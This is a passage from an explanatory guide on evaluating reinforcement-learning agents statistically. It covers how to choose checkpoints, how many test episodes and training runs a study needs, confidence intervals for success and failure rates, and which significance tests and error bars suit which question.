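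Using the same rule for every method also makes the comparison fairer to the baselines. *Credit Where It Matters* could still score a baseline at its earlier peak if it deteriorated late in training, so the new method couldn't win just because the baseline had trained for too long. But peak scores hide the deterioration, which is why Machado and colleagues object to best-policy scores. *Credit Where It Matters* therefore examines stability separately, using the complete training curves.

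### Averaging the final checkpoints

Averaging the last several checkpoints avoids the bias because the researcher doesn't pick a winner. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, trained agents to recommend videos to simulated users for 100 epochs, or rounds of training, and tested them with 100 episodes after each epoch. The score of each run was its average return over epochs 76 to 100:

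score = (R₇₆ + R₇₇ + … + R₁₀₀) / 25

Each score is therefore based on 2,500 episodes rather than the 100 from a single test. If the policies are about equally good, this makes the error from random variation between episodes five times smaller. It doesn't reduce the error from differences between runs, and the study had only three runs per method.

The average measures the expected return of a policy picked at random from the last quarter of training. It is useful for judging how well a method usually performs late in training, but it may not match the return of the policy someone would actually use. If an agent's return alternates between 900 and 300, its average is 600. An engineer who can test and save policies would use one that scores 900, while someone who stops training without testing is equally likely to get 900 or 300.

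An average over several checkpoints lags behind the latest policy if the agent is still improving, as an average of training episodes does. A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves more noise. Zhang and colleagues averaged five checkpoints, which gave them 500 episodes per run.

Corcoll and colleagues recommend a different rule for another experiment in the same paper, on recommending films, where they would report only the return after epoch 100. Both rules are defensible, but the resulting scores measure slightly different things. A researcher who chooses between such rules after seeing the results can also favour one method, even without choosing individual checkpoints.

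### Choosing a checkpoint of a language model

Testing every checkpoint of a language model can take a lot of computation, because the model must write many long answers for each test. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this computation in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* by using information the training program already records.

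Their method looks at the questions from the 100 training steps before each checkpoint. The model answers every question eight times, and the program measures how uncertain each answer was:

uncertainty = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave them. An answer made of unlikely tokens has high uncertainty. The method averages the uncertainty over the eight answers to each question, keeps the few per cent of questions with the highest averages, and scores the checkpoint by its average reward on them. The idea is that success on hard questions is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones.

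Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of up to about 1 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds each. They saved ten checkpoints per run and tested the selected ones on four other benchmarks, giving 12 combinations of model and benchmark per training set. Their selection method came first or tied for first in six of the 12 combinations with the first training set, nine with the second and five with the third. Keeping the last checkpoint did so in two, two and three, respectively. Choosing by validation did so in four with the first training set and none with the second.

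The poor result for validation is compatible with the control experiments because the two studies tested different things. Echevarrieta and colleagues validated and scored policies on the same task. Nguyen and colleagues validated models on problems like those in training, then scored them on other benchmarks, some of them much harder. The checkpoint that does best on familiar problems may not do best on new ones, so validation is more useful when it closely resembles the final test.

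The evidence for the uncertainty method is also weaker than the number of wins suggests. Nguyen and colleagues chose the percentage of questions to keep using accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of the four benchmarks. The method had the highest or joint-highest average in eight of nine cases on MATH-500, compared with about half of the cases on the other three benchmarks. Even half is better than the one in five expected if five equally good rules never tied, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, on a competition test with only 50 questions, one model averaged 55.0% with the uncertainty method and 54.2% with the last checkpoint, whose score had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over three seeds.

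The method's scores may also be noisy, because with eight questions per training step, 3% of the questions from 100 steps is only 24. Choosing a checkpoint this way takes little compute, which helps when separate validation would take too much, but so far the results cover only small models and mathematics problems.

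## How many evaluation episodes are enough

The number of test episodes a researcher needs depends on what they want to show. Ten per run can be plenty for estimating a method's average return. Ranking the policies from one run takes between five and 250 episodes, depending on the task. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures.

### Two sources of error in an average return

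Suppose a researcher trains R agents with the same method, tests each on S episodes, and reports the average of all R × S returns. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) derive how much this average would vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment.

Let r be the return of agent i in one episode, μᵢ the true average return of that agent, and μ the average over all the agents the method could produce. The error of a single return has two parts:

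r − μ = (μᵢ − μ) + (r − μᵢ)

The first part is how much better or worse agent i is than the method's average agent. It is the same in every episode of that run, so averaging over more episodes doesn't reduce it. The second part is the luck of the episode. It differs from one episode to the next, so averaging over S independent episodes divides its variance by S. The two parts are uncorrelated because luck averages out to zero for every agent, so their variances add. Averaging over R independent runs then divides both by R:

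variance of the reported mean = B/R + W/(R × S)

B is the between-run variance, or how much the true averages μᵢ differ. W is the within-run variance, or how much one agent's return varies between episodes, averaged over the agents. With unlimited episodes the second term disappears, but the first term, B/R, remains.

Bjorck and colleagues estimated both variances for an agent that learns to control simulated robots from camera images. On each of five DeepMind Control Suite tasks, they did ten training runs of 1,000 episodes and tested each agent on ten episodes. The last three columns of the table give the standard error of a ten-run average, calculated from their variances as the square root of the formula above.

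| Task | B | W | Standard error, 10 episodes per run | 100 episodes per run | Unlimited episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 80,003 | 1,922 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Hopper | 9,774 | 451 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Finger | 55,216 | 143,763 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Acrobot | 5,711 | 11,183 | 26.1 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| Reacher | 35,232 | 176,212 | 72.7 | 60.8 | 59.4 |

In Walker, extra episodes barely reduce the standard error. Most agents learn to walk, but a few fail early in training and never recover, and testing a failed agent 100 times adds little information. Extra episodes help more in Reacher, where the within-run variance is five times the between-run variance. Going from ten episodes to 100 reduces the standard error by about 16%. About four extra runs, tested on ten episodes each, would have the same effect.

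In Walker, consistent results within a run also don't imply consistent results between runs. An agent's return varies by only about 44 points between episodes (one standard deviation), while the agents' averages vary by about 283. Such a gap would undermine Verma's suggestion that one run can be enough if evidence from within it, such as a small spread between test questions, shows that other seeds would give similar results. Verma excludes training gains and claims of stability from this rule. The rule is safer for measuring a property of one finished model, such as its speed.

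Bjorck and colleagues chose these five tasks because earlier results had varied a lot between runs, and they note that extra episodes may help more on other tasks. Their estimates are also rough. Another table in the paper gives a standard deviation of 350 instead of 283 for ten runs of the same agent on Walker.

Estimating B also requires a correction. The averages of ten test episodes would differ between runs even if all the agents were equally good, so a researcher should subtract this noise:

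B ≈ (variance of the run averages) − W/S

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to separate the effect of chance events in the environment from that of an agent's own random choices, and replaces negative results with zero. Bjorck and colleagues don't mention the correction. If they didn't make it, the true B for Reacher would be about 17,600, and going from ten to 100 episodes would divide the standard error by 1.35.

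### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

Extra episodes may still be worthwhile when they have a small effect, because a test episode usually costs far less than a training run. Let a training run cost c_T and a test episode c_E, in computing time or any other unit. A total budget C then pays for R = C / (c_T + S × c_E) runs. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (B + W/S) × (c_T + S × c_E) / C

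Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on S. The term B × S × c_E grows with S because money spent on testing is no longer available for runs. The term W × c_T / S shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of episodes per run is

S = √( (W/B) × (c_T/c_E) )

Because the total budget doesn't appear in this formula, a researcher with a larger budget should train more agents and test each one on the same number of episodes as before.

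Each of these training runs lasted 1,000 episodes. If a run takes as much computation as 1,000 test episodes, then with the variances in the table, the best number of test episodes per run is about 5 for Walker, 7 for Hopper, 44 for Acrobot, 51 for Finger and 71 for Reacher. A test episode usually takes less computation than a training episode because the agent isn't learning. If it took a quarter as much, all these numbers would double.

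The exact number of evaluation episodes matters little. With 50 episodes per run, the standard error for both Walker and Reacher would be within about 2% of the lowest possible for the same budget. Running too few episodes can increase the error more than running too many. For Reacher, the standard error with one episode per run would be more than twice the minimum, while with 200 it would be only about 4% above the minimum.

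The calculation assumes that the researcher tests each agent once, at the end of training. Testing K checkpoints with S episodes each takes K times as many test episodes, so the best S shrinks by a factor of √K. For a learning curve with 100 points, the best S for Reacher falls from 71 to 7 episodes per point.

When simulation takes almost no compute, researchers can run far more steps for evaluation than for training. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, tested agents in small grid worlds at 1,000 points during training. They used one episode per test if the task was fully deterministic, since a second episode would have been identical, and 100 if the starting state or the effects of actions were random. In one version of the River Swim task, an agent trained for 40,000 steps, while its tests took 20 million.

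### Time limits on test episodes

A time limit affects W and the number of steps an episode takes. The car in the earlier example reaches the hilltop in 100 steps nine times out of ten and otherwise gets stuck until the limit. With a reward of −1 per step, the standard deviation of its return is 30 points if the limit is 200 steps, 120 if it is 500, and 2,970 if it is 10,000. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 10 points would take 9, 144 and about 88,000 episodes, respectively. The short limit makes the average return easier to estimate precisely, but that return barely reflects how long the car stays stuck.

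If success ends an episode early, bad policies take longer to test than good ones. In the robot simulations of *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), every failed attempt ran to the 15-second limit. Some tasks, such as River Swim, have no natural end, so the episode limit determines how much reward an agent can collect. Parisi and colleagues stopped River Swim episodes after 200 steps.

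When a test limits an agent's actions, the success rate measures how often the agent finishes the task within that limit, so two studies with different limits may report different rates for the same policy. For example, the language-model agents that Sakib tested could make at most 21 requests to software tools, and fewer on simpler tasks. The episode ended if an agent tried to exceed its limit.

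### Ranking the policies from one run

A researcher comparing policies from the same run, for example to choose a checkpoint, doesn't need to consider between-run variance. The number of episodes needed depends on how much returns vary from episode to episode and how close the policies' true mean returns are. If each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 100 points and the means differ by 20, it takes about 200 independent episodes per policy to make the difference twice its standard error.

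Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how many episodes it takes to rank all the policies of a run correctly. They ranked the policies by their average returns from 500 starting states, then ranked them again using a separate set of 5 to 500 starting states. They compared the two rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the mean correlation over 30 PPO runs per task. The last column gives the size of the smallest set for which the mean minus one standard deviation exceeded 0.95.

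| Task | Correlation with 5 episodes | With 50 episodes | Smallest set that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.978 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Swimmer | 0.974 | 0.997 | 25 |
| Walker2d | 0.952 | 0.992 | 25 |
| Ant | 0.922 | 0.988 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.898 | 0.983 | 50 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.892 | 0.961 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.835 | 0.950 | 250 |

The number of episodes needed varies too much between tasks for one number to suit them all. Lunar Lander may need more because many of its policies have similar returns, so small errors change their order. Even two separate sets of 500 episodes didn't rank the policies identically on that task; the correlation between the two rankings was 0.986.

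A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked policy is the best one. Each run includes poor early policies that are easy to tell from good later ones, so the correlation can be high even if the best few policies are in the wrong order. But a researcher who only wants a good policy doesn't need a perfect ranking, which is why five episodes per test could work well for validation in the previous section.

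Testing in stages can save episodes. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of an agent that balances a pole on a cart, tested each policy on one episode during training. The policy that did best in that episode was not necessarily the best in a longer evaluation. The study recommends using short tests to find promising policies and then testing only those at length.

### Testing policies on the same starting states

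Testing two policies on the same n starting states removes much of the noise that arises when one of them happens to draw easier states. When both policies' returns have variance W, the variance of the difference between their averages is

2W(1 − ρ) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the two policies' returns from the same starting state. Without pairing, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.8, pairing cuts the variance by 80%, so the example with a 20-point difference needs 40 episodes per policy instead of 200.

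Pairing works best for similar policies. *DC-Ada* (2026), a paper on adapting teams of robots, notes that the correlation is typically positive when one policy is a slightly changed version of the other and the two still behave alike. Neighbouring checkpoints usually meet both conditions. If one policy tends to do well where the other does badly, the correlation is negative and pairing makes the estimate of the difference less precise.

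Stable-Baselines3 draws new starting states for each evaluation by default, so researchers may have to set up the pairing themselves, as Echevarrieta and colleagues did. The rank correlations above come from paired tests, and a researcher who uses the default may need more episodes to get an equally reliable ranking.

Two policies can also share chance events later in an episode, although this is harder. If both draw from the same sequence of random numbers, they get out of step as soon as one uses an extra number. Sakib avoids this by attaching each random number to an event, such as the second request to a particular tool for a particular customer record. In his simulated office, where tool requests sometimes failed, these chance events accounted for 33 to 53% of the variance in reward on the same task. Sharing them would reduce the variance of a difference between two policies by the same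 percentage.

Sharing chance events between episodes of the same policy has the opposite effect on its average. If these events cause half of the variance, eight episodes with identical events are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8

The best design is therefore to use many different starting states and random sequences, and to test every policy once on each.

A fixed set of test episodes can become misleading if researchers use it too often. *Policy Search Using Paired Comparisons* (Strens and Moore, 2002) studied methods that improve a policy by repeatedly comparing it with alternatives. Paired comparisons helped, but always using the same starting states and random numbers led to policies that suited those episodes. This is another reason to compute the final score on episodes with new starting states, which can still be the same for every policy.

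Pairing test episodes reduces only the error from W. To reduce the error from B, researchers can try pairing whole training runs by giving both methods the same seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested this in an economic simulation that compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With one training objective, pairing narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the change in wealth inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027].

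Pairing training seeds may not work for robot control. Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of agents that started with the same network weights and the same initial experience but used different random numbers afterwards. The correlation between the paired agents' scores was close to zero. Sharma's seeds fixed all the random numbers, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, researchers should measure the correlation before relying on paired seeds.

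### Success rates

If an episode can only succeed or fail, its return is 1 or 0, and the within-run variance of a policy with success rate p is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5. The simplest 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it has zero width when every episode succeeds or every episode fails. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For k successes in n episodes, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

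[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists these intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Ten successes are consistent with a true rate from 72 to 100%, and ten failures with a rate from 0 to 28%. The next table shows how the interval shrinks with more episodes if 80% of them succeed.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
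| 8 of 10 | 49 to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58 to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71 to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77 to 82% |

Experiments with physical robots often use too few trials to detect even large differences. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers that propose methods for robot hands. Among the 39 that stated the number of trials per task or condition, the most common number was ten. Even with 20 trials each, a difference of 20 percentage points between two methods isn't statistically significant. The survey recommends about 100 trials to measure one success rate to within 10 points. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, used 40 episodes per condition and reports that this is too few to detect differences smaller than about 25 points.

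Pairing helps here too. Suppose policies A and B attempt a task from the same 100 starting positions. Both succeed from 60, both fail from 20, only A succeeds from 16, and only B succeeds from four, so their success rates are 76% and 64%. McNemar's test uses only the 20 positions where exactly one policy succeeded. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time. A standard test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 6% for a difference at least this large.

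*NeutronGym* (2026), which tests language models on designing scientific instruments, reports how many paired results differ along with the outcome of the statistical test, so readers can see how few episodes a conclusion may depend on. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 pairs are enough for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference if the two policies' results differ in 30% of pairs. Without pairing, detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60% would take about 95 episodes per policy.

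Scoring partial progress can further reduce the number of episodes needed, because it distinguishes a policy that nearly finishes the task from one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with a sequential test, which lets researchers check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. According to the survey, a difference that took 80 trials to establish with success or failure alone took 18 with a continuous score. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid with this kind of early stopping, because repeated checking makes it more likely that a convincing result will appear by chance.

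Running more episodes doesn't correct a flawed test. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, five of the 200 starting scenes were counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 1.1 to 5.7%, which excludes its true success rate of zero. The researchers removed the five scenes and watched a recording of every remaining success.

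A Wilson interval for a policy's success rate covers only the uncertainty from testing that policy on a limited number of episodes. In *SuperSuit* (2026), one robot policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, which gives an interval of 64 to 95%. The paper states that its intervals don't account for variation between training seeds or the effect of reporting the best of three checkpoints.

Treating episodes from the same run as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Suppose half of a method's runs produce agents that succeed 90% of the time and half produce agents that succeed 10% of the time. The variance in success rate between runs, B, is then 0.16, and the average variance between episodes within a run, W, is 0.09. With ten runs and 100 episodes per run, the standard error of the method's average success rate is 12.7 percentage points. A researcher who treated the results as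 1,000 independent episodes would calculate 1.6 points, an eighth of the correct figure.

### Rare failures

A policy that never fails in testing may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is approximately −q, so nq ≈ −ln 0.05 = 3.0, which gives

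q ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 such episodes, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. With ten episodes it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 episodes in total.

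Claims about safety need far more episodes than comparisons of average returns. Every episode helps estimate the average, but estimating how often a rare failure happens takes enough episodes to expect several failures. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that a test of 100 episodes will include no crash. Even if each crash lowers an episode's return by 1,000 points, crashes lower the average return by only 1 point, which is too little to notice in most comparisons.

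Showing that one policy is safer than another takes even more episodes. A researcher would need about 23,500 independent episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000.

The 3/n rule assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, 3,000 episodes from 50 starting states are only 50 different tests. A driving policy never tested on ice could fail on every icy road, however many test episodes it has completed.

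The bound also applies only to the policy the researcher tested. Suppose a researcher trains ten agents, tests each for millions of episodes, and finds none of them unsafe. By the same calculation, with training runs in place of episodes, up to 26% of the agents the method produces could still be unsafe.

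## How many training runs are enough

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same method and how small a gain the researcher wants to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. A method that occasionally fails completely can need more.

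### Why episodes and checkpoints can't replace runs

As the previous section showed, extra test episodes don't reduce the error that comes from differences between runs. Extra checkpoints from the same run don't either, because they all share its initial weights and early experience. If the run started badly, they may all be poor.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher trains one agent with each. Final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, but only 1 point between the late checkpoints of one run. The researcher tests 20 checkpoints from each run and treats them as independent results. The standard error of the difference then appears to be 1 × √(2/20), or 0.32 points, so any difference above about 0.64 points is significant in an ordinary test. But the difference between two runs actually has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2), so the researcher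 will find a significant difference about 93% of the time, even though the methods are equally good.

Verma also warns that, when planning an experiment, the standard deviation used to calculate the number of runs has to come from the final scores of independent runs with identical settings. Variation between checkpoints, or between samples of test questions, can't show how many runs are necessary.

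### Calculating the number of runs

Researchers usually use a significance test to decide whether a difference between methods is real. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. A false positive is a significant result when there is no true difference, and a false negative is a true difference that the test misses. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and experimenters usually aim for 80%.

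For two methods with the same standard deviation σ between runs, the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, α is the accepted rate of false positives, and β is the accepted rate of false negatives. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs, which is σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving Δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) for n gives the formula.

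Verma's language-model experiments had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The second column of the table uses this figure, and the third uses half of it.

| Gain to detect | Runs per method, σ = 5 points | Runs per method, σ = 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 4 |
| 3 points | 44 | 11 |
| 2 points | 99 | 25 |
| 1 point | 393 | 99 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Few researchers use nearly that many. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) counted the runs in 18 papers that used MuJoCo tasks at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Eleven papers used three to five runs, and only three papers used more than ten.

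A significant gain in a small experiment is usually an overestimate. With five runs per method and σ = 5, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so only an observed gain above 6.2 points is significant. If the true gain is 2 points, the experiment has about a 10% chance of a significant result, and any significant gain will be more than three times the true gain.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that training with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of training with the usual 16-bit weights, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to six or seven. The saving is useful only if a gain found in 4-bit training also holds in 16-bit training. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints from each run can also reduce σ. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of DQN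 agents kept fluctuating at the end of training, and scoring only the final checkpoint made the differences between runs larger.

### How often the tests are wrong

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, all using the same implementation of DDPG with the same settings. They scored each run by its last 100 evaluation episodes. One set did clearly better, with a p-value of 0.031, and a second kind of test also found a significant difference, so both tests gave a false positive. Henderson and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result by splitting ten TRPO runs with identical settings into two groups.

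The first test was Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

s₁ and s₂ are the measured standard deviations. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test doesn't assume that both methods have equal variance. With few runs, it requires a larger t because the standard deviations are uncertain.

The second test used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws n scores at random from each method's n runs, putting each score back after drawing it, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the difference between the averages of the two resampled sets and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval, and the result is significant if the interval excludes zero.

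Colas and colleagues measured how often the bootstrap and Welch's test give false positives by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant and testing whether the groups differed. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. The bootstrap gives more false positives because a handful of runs rarely includes the extremes of the distribution, so resampling them understates the uncertainty.

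"How Many Random Seeds?" recommends using Welch's test with a significance threshold stricter than 5%, and correcting for multiple comparisons. If ten independent comparisons of equally good methods each use a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which brings that chance back to 5% or less, but keeping the power at 80% then takes about 70% more runs.

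Researchers can estimate σ from a pilot study. For example, Colas and colleagues ran two versions of DDPG five times each and got average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test, but they calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size. They estimated that ten runs per version would reduce that chance to 19%, and with ten runs the difference was significant. Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The formula for a two-sided test gives 12 runs per version.

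A small pilot can also make the main experiment too small. Colas and colleagues calculated that a standard deviation estimated from 5 runs can easily be 40% too low. With that estimate, a researcher trying to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. But for many projects, a 20-run pilot would use up the whole budget.

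*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), a larger study, tried six tests on simulated scores and on 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, an improved version of DDPG. It concluded that researchers should never use the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs, up from the 20 the same researchers had suggested a year earlier. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, often gave false positives when only one method had a long tail of extreme scores, and more runs made the problem worse. The test is sensitive to whether a run of one method tends to beat a run of the other, which can happen even if their medians are equal.

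On HalfCheetah, SAC's average was 0.93 standard deviations higher than TD3's. Tests of the average needed 10 to 15 runs per method to detect this difference with 80% power, fewer than the 19 given by the formula. In the simulations, detecting a difference of two standard deviations took slightly more than ten runs, but the formula gives four. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are this small, partly because it treats σ as known.

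### Skewed scores and rare failures

The power formula and the t-tests work best when scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. To check whether they do, Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and scored each run by its average return over all of training. Only about 32% of the score distributions showed no significant departure from normality. Many of the others had a long tail on one side or two separate peaks.

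A test comparing agents can still be valid despite these departures from normality, because the average of many runs can be close to normally distributed even if individual runs are not. With 100 runs, a normality test can also detect departures too small to matter. But long tails and separate groups of failed runs cause problems in small experiments.

Suppose a method fails in 30% of its runs, as PPO did on the pendulum task described earlier. For illustration, let failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 800, so the average is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. A new method that fails half as often would average 680. Using each method's own standard deviation in the formula, detecting this improvement takes about 118 runs per method. With five runs each, the new method will often appear no better, or even worse.

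Rarer failures can be missing from the data. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN ten times on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and every run did well. But in a larger set of runs, about 5% did very badly. The ten runs therefore overestimated DQN's average performance and made it look much more consistent than it was. They used different methods to calculate confidence intervals from the ten runs, and four of the intervals did not include the average of 250 runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no such failure, so this result was not unusual.

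A fifth interval, based on Bernstein's inequality, makes few assumptions about the scores and did include the average. But it was so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, and 30 for an accurate average. But 30 runs still have a 21% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

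Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default test because it doesn't assume a normal distribution, but Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test because it gives fewer false positives in small experiments. With five or ten runs, the evidence favours Welch's test. Neither test can account for a failure that didn't occur in any of the sampled runs.

### What different error bars show

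Papers often draw a shaded band around a learning curve. The band may show how much individual runs differ or how uncertain their average is, and the two kinds of band can look very different. The table uses the invented method that fails in 30% of its runs.

| Measure | Question it answers | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How far do runs typically lie from the average? | 367 | 367 |
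| Standard error | How far is the measured average likely to be from the true one? | 116 | 37 |
| 95% confidence interval | What range of true averages fits the data? | average ± 262 | average ± 73 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | What range holds the middle 90% of the runs in the experiment? | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 |
| Tolerance interval | What range holds 90% of all the runs the method could produce, with 95% confidence? | too few runs | 0 to 800 |

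The standard error and the width of the confidence interval shrink towards zero as runs are added, so they can't show how risky it is to train a single agent. An engineer who will use only one agent needs to know the spread between runs, while a researcher comparing methods on average performance needs the confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) makes this distinction and suggests reporting both the standard deviation and the confidence interval where appropriate.

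That paper calculates the interval as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is accurate only with many runs. With few runs, the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Patterson and colleagues give multipliers of 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. With three runs and a multiplier of 1.96, the "95%" interval contains the true average only about 81% of the time, even when scores are normally distributed.

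The standard deviation can also be misleading. In the example, the band of one standard deviation around the average runs from 193 to 927, which leaves out the failed runs and extends above the best score any run achieves. Tanaka and Mahmood found that a band of one standard deviation also missed the failed PPO runs on the pendulum task. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead, divided by the range of possible returns so that readers can compare tasks.

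A percentile range describes only the runs in the experiment, whereas a tolerance interval is wider to allow for runs nobody has done. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, a researcher needs at least 46 runs for even the range from the lowest to the highest score to be a valid tolerance interval of the kind in the table. With ten runs, this range has only a 26% chance of including at least 90% of all possible runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals harder to interpret and prefer plain percentiles. The choice makes little difference with their 100 runs, but with ten runs, plain percentiles leave out a lot of uncertainty.

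The Wilson interval from the previous section can also estimate the chance that a new training run will succeed, with runs in place of episodes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* trained 50 agents for each method. When all 50 reached the required stage of the task, the interval for a new run's chance of reaching it was 92.9 to 100%.

To compare two methods, a researcher should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their average scores, since the methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Suppose the averages are 10 points apart and each has a standard error of 3. The 95% intervals around the averages extend 5.9 points either way and overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference is 1.7 to 18.3, which excludes zero.

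*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends confidence intervals in place of significance tests. Readers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that two methods are equally good, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. An interval shows how large the difference could be in either direction. A reliable interval still requires enough runs, so using intervals doesn't reduce the number an experiment needs.

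### The interquartile mean and the dispute over trimming

The same paper proposes the interquartile mean for summarising results over many tasks. To compute it, a researcher rescales the scores to make them comparable, pools the scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Five runs on each of 26 Atari games give 130 scores, and discarding 32 from each end leaves 66 to average.

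The ordinary mean can depend heavily on one task. If an agent scores 50 times the human level on one of 26 games, that game alone adds 1.9 to the mean, twice as much as matching human players on all the other games would add. The median of the games' average scores avoids this problem but ignores too much, because a method could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median also varies more between repeated experiments than the interquartile mean does.

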